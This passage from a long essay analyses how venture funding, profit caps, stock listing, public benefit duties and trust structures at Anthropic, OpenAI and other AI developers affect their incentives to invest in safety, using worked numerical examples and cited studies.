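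The worry is reasonable but so far mostly a prediction, since most employees cannot sell or give away much of their stock until spring 2027. A donor who wanted to reduce the problem in advance could sell quickly and make grants that cover many years. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation in Africa, supports making long grants. It finds that project grants can pay for good individual evaluations but suit standing teams badly, because such teams have to follow a model through its updates and build up expertise.

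Another proposal, in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), puts a separately governed administrator between donors and evaluators. The administrator collects the money and pays evaluators when they reach agreed milestones, without seeing their findings. A donor with Anthropic shares could then fund evaluations without choosing the evaluators or rewarding favorable results. Developers would still control access to unreleased models. METR, which tests frontier models before release, has broadened its funding to avoid depending on one source, but it can do this testing only while OpenAI and Anthropic choose to give it access.

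## Venture capital

A venture fund invests money that pension funds, universities and rich families promise at the start, and it typically lasts about ten years. Its managers choose most of the companies in the first few years and spend the rest of the fund's life helping them grow, selling the shares and paying out the proceeds. They usually charge a yearly fee of about 2% of the money and keep about a fifth of the profit. They want good results early because they often ask the same investors to join their next fund before the current one has ended.

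Most start-ups fail, so a fund's result depends on a few very large successes. Suppose a fund puts $50 million into each of ten companies, and its investors hope to get back three times their money, or $1.5 billion. If seven companies return nothing and two return only what the fund paid, the last has to return $1.4 billion, or 28 times the fund's investment in it. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026), a legal study of how AI companies divide control and profit, argues that the chance of such returns makes backing inexperienced founders with unproven technology a viable business.

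### What the fund gets for its money

Venture funds usually buy preferred shares, which give them a choice when someone buys the company. They can take a fixed amount, typically what they invested, before the ordinary shareholders get anything, or they can convert to ordinary shares and take their percentage of the price. Suppose a fund pays $50 million for a quarter of a company. If the company sells for less than $50 million, the fund takes everything. If it sells for between $50 million and $200 million, the fund takes $50 million, and above that it converts and takes a quarter. A cautious plan that ends in a $180 million sale is therefore worth no more to this fund than one that ends in a $60 million sale, although the difference matters a great deal to the founders.

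The investor who leads a large round usually gets a board seat. Founders tend to control the board at first, then split the seats equally with investors, with an independent director to break ties. Investors may hold a majority in later years, but they often have vetoes over major decisions long before that.

Staged financing gives venture capitalists influence even without a vote, especially when the company is short of cash. The company can look for money elsewhere, but other investors will wonder why the existing ones, who know it best, have refused to invest more.

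Weiss shows how this can defeat even perfectly public-spirited directors. In his example, a product would be worth 5 to society as it stands and 15 with one more safety feature. The company is nearly out of money, and its investor threatens to stop funding it unless it releases the product immediately. The directors give in, because 5 is better than nothing, and society loses 10. If the unfinished product would do net harm of 5, they close the company instead, and society loses the 5 that the finished product would have been worth. Carrying out the threat would also cost the investor its stake, so the directors might refuse, expecting it to back down. But a fund that expects most of its companies to fail can probably accept losing one more.

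### The argument about speed and risk

The argument that venture capital favours speed rests mostly on how delay affects annual returns. Tripling an investment in five years earns about 25% a year, while tripling it in six earns about 20%. A developer that spends an extra year on safety tests would have to sell for about a quarter more to give its investors the same annual return. According to industry figures that Weiss cites, American start-ups between 2011 and 2023 took on average five to eight years from their first venture investment to reach a stock-market listing, and five to six years to reach a sale. A fund with a ten-year life can therefore allow some delay, but not a decade of research followed by a slow search for customers.

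The case about risk is easier to see with an invented example. A fund has a $50 million stake in an AI developer, which has two possible plans:

- Plan A returns $150 million to the fund for certain and harms nobody.
- Plan B has a 10% chance of returning $2.5 billion to the fund and otherwise returns nothing. It also has a 5% chance of an accident that causes $10 billion of external harm.

The fund expects $250 million from plan B (10% of $2.5 billion), $100 million more than from plan A, so it prefers B. Plan B's expected harm to outsiders is $500 million (5% of $10 billion), none of which falls on the fund. A fund that counted more than a fifth of that harm in its decision would choose A.

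Spreading money over many companies makes plan B more attractive to the fund without making it any safer for the public. A fund with one company following plan B has a 90% chance of losing everything. With ten companies that follow plan B independently, the chance that none succeeds falls to 35%, and the fund expects $2.5 billion instead of the certain $1.5 billion from plan A. But the chance of at least one accident rises to 40%, and the expected external harm rises to $5 billion. The managers may like plan B even more than their investors do, since they keep a fifth of any profit but don't repay a fifth of any loss. They may also fear it, because they have a 35% chance of returning nothing and never raising another fund.

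Whether plan B is bad for society overall depends on numbers the fund has no reason to look at. If the fund owns a quarter of the company, the owners together expect to gain $400 million by switching from A to B, which is less than the expected harm. If it owns a tenth, they expect to gain $1 billion, and B might be worth its risks even before counting the benefit to customers, though the people who gain would still be different from the people who get hurt.

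The fund's preference also depends on who pays for an accident. Suppose the fund owns a quarter of the company, which makes the company worth $10 billion if plan B succeeds. Suppose also that only a successful product has enough users to cause a $10 billion accident. Half of the successes then end in such an accident. If courts make the company pay in full, those successes are worth nothing to the fund, and the expected return from plan B drops to $125 million. The fund now prefers plan A on financial grounds alone. This holds only if the accident happens while the fund still owns its shares, or if buyers of the shares can see the danger.

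The argument also applies only when the more profitable plan is the more dangerous one. If customers prefer the more reliable model, a fund that wants a huge success would want the developer to be careful.

### Evidence on patience

Venture investors differ considerably in how quickly they give up on a company. In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, Tian and Wang (2014) studied companies that had venture backing before going public. They measured each investor's tolerance for failure by its willingness to keep funding underperforming ventures. Companies with more tolerant investors were significantly more innovative, and tolerance mattered most for ventures with a high risk of failure.

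Tian and Wang tested whether tolerant investors simply pick more inventive companies, and concluded that this did not explain their results. They also found that investors become less tolerant when they are short of capital or worried about their own careers, and that less experienced venture firms are more exposed to both pressures. The sample contains only companies successful enough to go public, so it provides little evidence of how tolerance affects the many that never do.

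A safety-focused developer would probably prefer a tolerant investor, who might keep funding it after it cancelled a release and missed its revenue target. But the study measured innovation, which can come from dangerous work as well as safety work. The same is true of the Hughes investigators' citations.

Tolerance also has a drawback in the theoretical paper *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, because an investor who promises to stand by companies through early failure will choose companies that are less likely to fail. Suppose testing an idea costs $10 million and the idea has a 10% chance of working, in which case it is worth $150 million. An investor who stops after a failed test spends $10 million for an expected return of $15 million. One who has promised another $10 million after a failure expects to spend $19 million, and so turns the idea down. If every investor competes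 for founders by offering tolerant terms, the most experimental projects may get no funding. A safety start-up with a very unusual idea may therefore have to accept an investor who will stop funding it after an early failure.

Evidence from cancer research bears more directly on whether private money avoids work that takes long to pay off. Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, compared research on cancers with different survival rates. A company that wants to sell a cancer drug in the United States typically has to show that it helps patients live longer. With very ill patients the answer comes quickly, but with healthier patients it may take ten years or more. The Journalist's Resource gives the resulting pattern:

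| Group of patients | Five-year survival | Clinical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has spread to other organs | about 10% | about 12,000 |
| Cancer still in one place | 70% | just over 6,000 |
| Cancer that has returned | not well defined | more than 17,000 |
| Very early cancer that has not invaded nearby tissue | not well defined | fewer than 200 |
| Prevention | not well defined | fewer than 500 |

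These counts could also arise because early cancers are harder to treat with drugs, or because dying patients want new drugs more urgently. The economists therefore looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, where regulators routinely accept blood-cell counts as an early sign that a drug works (a surrogate endpoint). Trials for the less deadly blood cancers so need not take longer than trials for the deadlier ones. If slow trials were discouraging research, patients with milder blood cancers should have done better over time than patients with other mild cancers.

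The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) explains that survival figures from 1973 to 2003 fit that prediction. Survival improved for both mild and deadly blood cancers, while among other cancers it improved mostly for the deadliest. The ASCO Post reports that people diagnosed in 2003 alone lost an estimated 890,000 life-years because companies had invested too little in the slower drugs. The economists value the missing treatments at tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States.

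Budish and colleagues propose two reasons why companies favor drugs with shorter trials, impatient investors and the patent system. Companies usually file patents before trials begin, so a 20-year patent leaves up to 17 years of protected sales after a three-year trial, but only up to eight after a 12-year trial. Even an infinitely patient owner would therefore prefer the drug with the shorter trial. AI developers rely much less on drug-style patents, so only part of the effect is likely to apply to them. The study also compares types of research project rather than types of funder, and many of the companies that run cancer trials are large listed firms with no venture investors.

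The blood-cancer result suggests a remedy, since private companies paid for treatments with slow benefits once they had an early measure that regulators trusted. An equally trusted early measure of AI safety might persuade a venture fund to pay for work whose benefit is preventing an accident twelve years later. But a developer can train its model to do well on a safety test without making it safer, a problem that patients' blood counts do not have.

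### OpenAI's profit cap

In 2019, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit, which also controlled the company. Employees with a share in the profits had a cap too. Later investors reportedly accepted lower caps, and the rumoured figure for Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 was 20 times.

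OpenAI said the cap would spread the wealth from a very successful AI and encourage investors and staff to balance profit with safety. Plans A and B show how much the second purpose depends on the level of the cap. With a cap of 100 times its $50 million stake, the fund could earn up to $5 billion, so the cap would not affect a $2.5 billion success and the fund would still prefer plan B. With a cap of 20 times its stake, the fund could earn at most $1 billion. Plan B would then be worth only $100 million on average, and the fund would choose plan A. The fund's choice changes when the cap is 30 times its stake.

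Weiss objects that capping an investor's profits changes their appetite for every kind of financial risk, including risks worth taking for safety. He imagines a $100 million company owned equally by Romeo, whose profits are capped, and Juliette, whose profits are not. A proposed safety feature has a 50% chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million because it costs more than it saves. Juliette's expected gain is $2.5 million, so she supports the feature, but whether Romeo does depends on his cap.

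| Romeo's cap | If the feature costs more than it saves | If the feature pays off | Average change for Romeo |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | none |
| $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | loses $2.5 million |
| $500 million | $45 million | $60 million | gains $2.5 million |

With the middle cap, Romeo would vote against a feature that is good for both the company and the public, because he would share the losses but not the gains. The low cap makes him indifferent, so even a slight concern for other people would lead him to vote for it. The high cap makes no difference.

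The example is correct, but it treats safety as a gamble, and much safety work is closer to insurance. Suppose instead that without the feature the company has a 90% chance of being worth $110 million and a 10% chance of being worth nothing after an accident. With the feature, it is certain to be worth $100 million. Juliette expects $49.5 million without the feature and $50 million with it, so she gains $0.5 million. Romeo, capped at $50 million, expects $45 million without it and $50 million with it, so he gains $5 million, ten times as much as Juliette. A cap close to what investors expect to earn would therefore strengthen their support for precautions that prevent disasters and weaken their support for uncertain safety research that might be very profitable.

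Weiss also argues that a cap on returns has little effect on investors who profit in other ways, such as corporate venture funds that want early access to a technology. A cap may deter ordinary venture funds, which need a few enormous winners to cover their losses. A cap of 100 times the investment would seldom deter them, but one low enough to change their behaviour probably would.

### Money tied to a new legal form

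By October 2024 OpenAI needed far more money, and it raised $6.6 billion. According to a Reuters report that Weiss quotes, investors made the funding conditional on OpenAI changing its corporate structure and removing the cap on their profits within two years.

OpenAI's next funding round set a more exact financial penalty for failing to reorganise. In an April 2025 notice, the Japanese investment company SoftBank said it would lead an investment of up to $40 billion, with $10 billion paid first and $30 billion in December. If OpenAI had not reorganised by the end of 2025, the total could fall to $20 billion. OpenAI, which was spending heavily on computing power, could therefore lose half of the money if it did not change its legal form. SoftBank is a much larger investor than an ordinary venture fund, but it staged its financing as venture funds do.

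OpenAI completed its reorganisation in October 2025, and it says that all shareholders now own the same kind of conventional stock. Investors had made half of a very large funding round depend on the company's legal form, which almost certainly sped up the change. OpenAI's managers wanted it too, and had argued publicly in December 2024 that investors providing this much money expected ordinary shares. The first plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control of the company, but OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after former employees, AI researchers and others objected. The investors therefore did not get everything in the original plan, despite the condition they had set.

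Neither condition, as reported, covered safety tests or release dates. Any effect on safety would come later and indirectly, through shareholders whose gains from a very large success are no longer capped. In the example above, removing a cap of 20 times would move the fund from plan A back to plan B, but removing a cap of 100 times would change nothing. OpenAI had not published the caps that applied to its later investors, so it is hard to say how much their incentives changed.

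### Founders who can choose their investors

Founders whom every investor wants to back can refuse such pressure, and Anthropic's early rounds show how much bargaining power they can have. Its first large round, in 2021, raised $124 million, against a median of $11 million for rounds of that type. Its second raised $580 million, against a median of $23 million. Jaan Tallinn led the first and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX led the second, and both were known for their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic could raise large sums from people who already shared its worries, so any careful decision it made in those years is weak evidence of what ordinary venture investors would have allowed.

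Most founders have no such choice. Weiss notes that venture firms meet dozens of companies for each one they back, so an unusual legal structure can be enough to make them reject a company. Famous founders can also lose their advantage as they need more money. OpenAI capped its investors' profits in 2019, but by 2024 investors could ask it to remove the cap because few others could invest billions of dollars.

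Safe Superintelligence has perhaps gone furthest in using its founder's reputation to avoid commercial pressure. The company says on its website that its business model, which is to build one product and sell nothing before then, leaves "safety, security, and progress" all "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It does not credit unusually patient investors there. Its investors include large venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, whose funds, like any others, must eventually return money.

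The plan seems to have removed the pressure for early revenue, since investors had put in $7 billion by mid-2026 without seeing any. But the company still needs a huge success. It raised money in April 2025 at a reported valuation of $32 billion, so an investor who hoped for ten times their money would need it to become worth at least $320 billion. Without smaller products, all of that value has to come from superintelligence or from whatever the company builds instead.

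Safe Superintelligence may also change its plan for reasons unrelated to its investors. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that the company might release something earlier if superintelligence took longer than expected, or because people benefit from seeing powerful AI at work in the world. Globes reported in 2026 that the company might soon unveil a language model. If it does, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether impatient shareholders influenced the decision.

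Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up, has a product much closer to its safety research. It develops interpretability tools, which help people see and change what happens inside an AI model. It raised $50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Customers can use the same tools to find out why a model fails or what a biology model has learned about disease. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, work on the product makes some safety work easier, so a revenue target should do less damage than it would at a laboratory whose research has no buyers. Pressure to earn revenue is more likely to affect which problems Goodfire studies. A method that improves a customer's model this year will earn more than one that might expose a deceptive superintelligence in ten years, even if the second matters more to the public.

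Conjecture, which Connor Leahy and two colleagues founded in London in 2022, planned from the start to fund research on controlling advanced AI by selling products. In 2023 it released Verbalize, a speech-to-text tool. Transcription customers pay for accuracy and speed, so engineers who improve the tool do little for the control of advanced AI. Several of Conjecture's early backers were wealthy individuals, such as the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who could wait longer for a return than a ten-year fund could. The need to sell products came mainly from the founders' decision to run a company with far less money than Safe Superintelligence, whose founders, including Gross, were able to raise $1 billion before they had a product.

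## Stock-market listing and the legal limits on shareholders

A venture fund must eventually sell its shares, and few buyers outside the stock market can afford a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Employees paid partly in shares also want to sell some, and a listing can raise more money than private investors could easily supply. A developer that takes venture money and succeeds will therefore probably list, unless another company buys it first.

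A listed company has to publish its results every quarter, and its share price tends to fall when they are worse than analysts expected. Investors can expect very fast growth. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, but Mowshowitz called this "not good growth". He estimates from prediction markets that the company's value fell by about 4% on the news, which would be $56 billion at the valuation of about $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic listed soon afterwards. If holding back a model for a month caused a similar disappointment, everyone who owned shares, including much of the staff, would see their value fall the same day.

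Shareholders who lose money after bad news often sue, claiming that the company misled them. This can favour safety, since a developer that exaggerates how well it tested a model risks a lawsuit if the model then causes an expensive accident. But these suits depend on showing that the company's statements were misleading, so a developer that warned investors of the danger and released the model anyway has a fairly good defence.

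A listing also exposes a company to takeover bids. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), argues that when Elon Musk bought Twitter, his offer was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum.

On the other hand, a listed developer depends less on any one backer. In Weiss's example of an investor who forces an early release, the company is nearly out of money and has nobody else to ask. A listed company can sell new shares to thousands of buyers while its share price holds up. It also has to disclose more. A month before Anthropic listed, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, complained that the terms of the trust with power over the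 company's board were still secret. Some of those terms are now in the prospectus.

### What happens to research after a listing

Companies often list just after a breakthrough, so their research would probably look worse afterwards even if the listing had no effect. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2011) addresses this by comparing companies that completed a listing with companies that filed for one in the same year and then withdrew. This comparison is also imperfect, because a company may withdraw when its research is going badly or when it has found other funding.

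Companies also withdraw because the market drops while they are looking for buyers for their shares, which has little to do with their research. Bernstein used the Nasdaq's movement in the two months after each filing as a source of chance variation in which companies listed (an instrumental variable). As an invented example, suppose that 90% of companies that file before a rise in the market complete their listing, against 70% of those that file before a fall. Suppose also that later patents from the first group receive 1.1 times the usual number of citations, and those from the second receive 1.2 times. If the market affected citations only through listings, then 20 percentage points more listings lowered average citations by 0.1 times the usual number, so a listing lowers a company's citations by 0.5 times the usual number.

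The method fails if a falling market damages research other than by discouraging companies from listing. Bernstein found that companies that faced a falling market after filing to go public resembled the others that filed that year in their earlier patents, finances, age and venture backing. He also compared each patent's citations with those of other patents from the same year and field, so the effect of a slump across a whole field should mostly cancel out.

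Going public lowered the quality of a company's own patents, measured by citations, by about 50% in the 2011 draft and about 40% in the version published in 2015. The number of patents did not change. The companies' most valuable inventors became more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less-cited work. The listed companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other firms. Within five years, more than a fifth of their patents had been acquired this way, and these were better than the ones they developed themselves.

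Bernstein offers two explanations. Managers could lose their jobs if a project fails, so they may choose conventional projects that the stock market understands. Inventors may also try less hard, or leave, once their stake in the company shrinks and they can sell it. He cannot rule out the second explanation, but he finds some support for the first. Patent quality fell less, and fewer inventors left, at companies where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove.

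Patent quality doesn't measure safety, and the two could even move in opposite directions. A listed developer that gave up its most ambitious ideas might become safer if those ideas were new ways to make models more capable, but less safe if they were long-term research on controlling models. Patents also miss safety work such as three extra months of testing. The finding about departures probably applies better to safety, since safety researchers who can sell their shares can also afford to leave. If Bernstein's explanation about managers is right, the pressure should be weaker in a company whose founders cannot be voted out.

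### What Anthropic sold

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that the public offering raised $93.5 billion at $83 a share, with $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven technology companies, most of them suppliers, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the same price. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees.

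Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing, at roughly $900 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. The proceeds of the listing alone cover more than a year of those payments. Anthropic could cancel a release next spring without running out of cash, but its later spending commitments are so large that it still needs revenue to grow quickly.

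The company has five classes of shares, and the public could buy only one of them.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Claim on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote a share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
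| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose all three. As Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Anthropic warns buyers in the filing that they will generally be unable to affect any vote "regardless of how they vote". Even a hostile bidder who bought every share on the market could be outvoted.

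The founders' special share is a single share that new stock cannot dilute. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Lichtenberg notes that the founders would keep this vote even if they gave away 98% of their ordinary shares.

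Investors usually dislike control without ownership, because people who control a company but own little of it may waste its money. Such control is less clearly bad for safety. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price. Because the founders have pledged to give most of these away, they would personally lose less money by cancelling a profitable release. But the share structure doesn't require them to cancel one, and they could just as easily use their control to speed up releases.

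Founder control is also becoming common among companies without a safety mission. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Selection probably explains the difference, since founders of the most promising companies are best able to insist on keeping control.

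In the filing, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. In his reading, its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI (recursive self-improvement), and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Many safety researchers consider that kind of development especially dangerous. A company that tells shareholders such development is necessary will find it harder to explain a decision to slow it down, although shareholders could not vote against that decision.

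### The public benefit duty

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its shareholders' returns, its stated purpose, and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the decision to deploy an AI system as an example. When directors make that decision, they can consider harm to outsiders, even if doing so lowers profits.

The balancing duty mostly protects directors who want to be careful. Had Twitter been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have weighed a sale's effect on public debate against Musk's price. The duty does much less to compel directors who don't want to be careful. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and in a listed company they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 shares.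 A hospital harmed by an attack that criminals carried out with a model's help could not sue on this ground.

A charity could buy $2 million of shares and bring a case, but it would probably lose. The law treats directors as having met the duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. A board that read a safety report, discussed it for an hour and released the model would very likely meet that standard.

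The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has served its purpose. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress towards five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice backed by law. It is the first of these reports, which Anthropic promises to publish every year. Anthropic chose the goals and wrote the assessment, as the law allows, and the trust added a commentary at the end.

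Experience from other companies is limited. ABC News names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software firm Veeva Systems among the few listed public benefit corporations, all far smaller than Anthropic. None of them is likely to face a choice between a very profitable product and a catastrophe. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly". There is no well-known case in which the legal duty alone made one of these companies give up a large profit.

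### The trust that elects the majority

Anthropic evidently expected this problem. It says it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because the legal latitude was not enough. The trust has five seats, and four were filled at the time of the listing, by Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. According to Anthropic (2026), they own no Anthropic shares, so a higher share price does not make them richer. Zinner explains that trustees serve renewable one-year terms and appoint new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board.

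The trustees could make Anthropic hold back a finished model only through the board. They would have to persuade the four directors they had elected, or replace them with people who agreed. Those four would then have to outvote the other three directors, and the board could instruct the chief executive or dismiss him. This would take time, so the trustees would need to know about the danger early. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the charter in force before the listing required the company to give the trustees advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

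The trust can also lose its majority by failing to fill a seat. In October 2026, one of its four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and loops found that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Zinner adds that one of the four appointments now needs a further approval, so the trust may not be able to fill its majority alone.

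The trust's appointees, who include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, give some idea of how it sees its job. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair. Experienced executives may be better than researchers at questioning a chief executive, but may find it harder to tell when a model is dangerous.

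### Who can overrule the trustees

Until the listing, a large enough majority of investors could change the trust or take away its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental arrangement and said the required majority would grow as the trust gained power. It did not publish the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the website AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked.

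The failsafe was not in the company's charter. In October, loops read the charter and found only one clause for converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one. That clause required both the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. He concluded that the investors' power must lie in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

The power to overrule the trust has since moved to insiders. By Mowshowitz's account of the filing, the founders, who hold 50.1% of the general vote, can overrule it by acting together with the employees, who have limited votes attached to their Class E shares. The founders cannot do it without the employees. Outside investors cannot do it without the founders, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the general vote and the strategic partners have none.

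This makes the trust safer from investors who want faster growth, but not from a popular chief executive. The trustees are most likely to be needed when they disagree with the founders about a release, and the founders would then need only the staff's support. Many employees own ordinary shares and would lose money if a release were cancelled, but they also tend to have joined because of the company's mission, so some might side with the trustees. The protection from the employees' vote depends heavily on the majority required, since a few hundred worried researchers could block a change that needed 90% of the staff but not one that needed half.

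The founders' power ends when too few of them remain, but the trust's power does not expire, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually. For now, the founders have the stronger position in most disputes, and there is no well-known example of the trust blocking a release or making the company give up revenue. The lack of such examples is only weak evidence that the trust is powerless, because managers who expect the trustees to object may never propose the riskiest plans.

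It is unclear who could make the trustees act if they did nothing. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) describe the trust's original design, on which they had advised Anthropic as outside lawyers. It let the company and large, long-standing shareholders sue to enforce the trust's terms. Neither has an obvious reason to sue on behalf of a member of the public who wants a profitable model withdrawn.

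### The Ben & Jerry's argument

Most critics fear that such trustees will do too little. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that trustees may also do too much, harming both investors and the trustees' own mission. The two Harvard lawyers wrote the paper in May 2026, before Anthropic changed its rules. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

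Fried and Reiter start from the accountability of people they call mission guardians, who choose their own successors and can override investors. Investors can replace ordinary directors who perform badly, but nobody outside the group can easily remove guardians who misjudge what humanity needs. This is ordinarily true of Anthropic's trustees, though the founders and employees can now step in.

Fried and Reiter add that nobody can design a bonus for benefiting humanity, because the goal is too open-ended to measure. This may matter less than it seems, since Holmstrom and Milgrom's result supports paying a fixed fee rather than a bonus for such work. But an arrangement with no accountability depends entirely on whether the guardians care about doing the job well.

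When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a separate board of independent directors who would choose their own successors. The directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. The two sides settled their conflicts privately for about twenty years. In July 2021, against Unilever's wishes, the independent directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they considered sales there inconsistent with its mission.

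Several US states sold their Unilever securities, customers organised boycotts, and the dispute led to lawsuits in two countries. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the fight, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors had therefore hurt the investors and brought about the opposite of what they intended, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

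Their other case is OpenAI. On November 17, 2023, the directors of its nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Fried and Reiter believe the directors acted at least partly for safety reasons. The result was that Altman stayed and some of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors.

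The OpenAI case supports the argument less well than the ice cream case does. According to OpenAI's 2024 summary, an outside law firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. Former directors have described a broader failure of oversight, so safety may have mattered indirectly. Even so, it would be a stretch to say that the directors made the world more dangerous by stopping a dangerous product.

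Both boards also failed because they had less practical power than their legal documents suggested. Unilever controlled the business and could hand the brand to the licensee. OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave for Microsoft, and without them the directors would have controlled very little. These cases support the usual fear that guardians will be too weak about as well as they support Fried and Reiter's fear that they will be too strong. A board that controlled enough money and staff to enforce its decisions might have hurt investors in both cases, but it probably wouldn't have ended up with the opposite of what it wanted.

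Fried and Reiter admit that their sample is tiny. They count only three companies in which guardians with power over investors had a mission sharply at odds with profit. The third is Anthropic, and even Ben & Jerry's had two quiet decades. They leave out the foundation-controlled drug company Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey because those missions fit well with investors' interests, and they leave out Bosch and Patagonia, which have no outside investors. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of severe conflict, but they remove most of the cases in which a mission-minded owner and a large business worked well together.

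Fried and Reiter also assume that if one developer gives up a profitable opportunity for safety's sake, a competitor without guardians will take it, so guardians at one or two companies would do little for society. This depends on how close the competitor is. Holding back achieves almost nothing if the competitor could release an equally dangerous model the next day, but if it is six months behind, the public gains six months to prepare, and the careful developer's warning may persuade a government to act.

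Fried and Reiter propose protecting investors with what they call a kill switch, and use Anthropic's old failsafe as their example. They accept that guardians whom investors can dismiss will be less able to protect everyone else. They also predict that few companies will deliberately adopt guardians whom investors cannot remove. Anthropic has since gone some way towards adopting such guardians, and outsiders still paid $119.5 billion for its shares in the listing and the private sale. The buyers may have trusted seven founders with about $140 billion of their own in the company to restrain the trustees. They may also have cared more about growth than about governance.

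### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business in the reorganisation of October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the foundation received about 26% of its shares, then worth around $130 billion. The foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors regardless of how many shares it owns, whereas Anthropic's trust elects four out of seven.

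Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation gains when the share price rises. It also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Under the old profit cap, the nonprofit would have received everything above the investors' maximum. It now has a large stake in the company's gains below that level too, so a cautious delay that lowered the company's value by $100 billion would cost its charitable programmes about $26 billion. Its directors might sincerely conclude that the money would do more good than the delay.

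OpenAI's rules on safety are stricter than Anthropic's because the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have challenged its reorganisation, negotiated conditions for letting it go ahead. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board.

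But almost all the foundation's other directors sat on both boards at the time of the reorganisation. The conditions required only that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, have no seat on the company's board. A director who has just approved a release for the company is unlikely to overturn it for the foundation.

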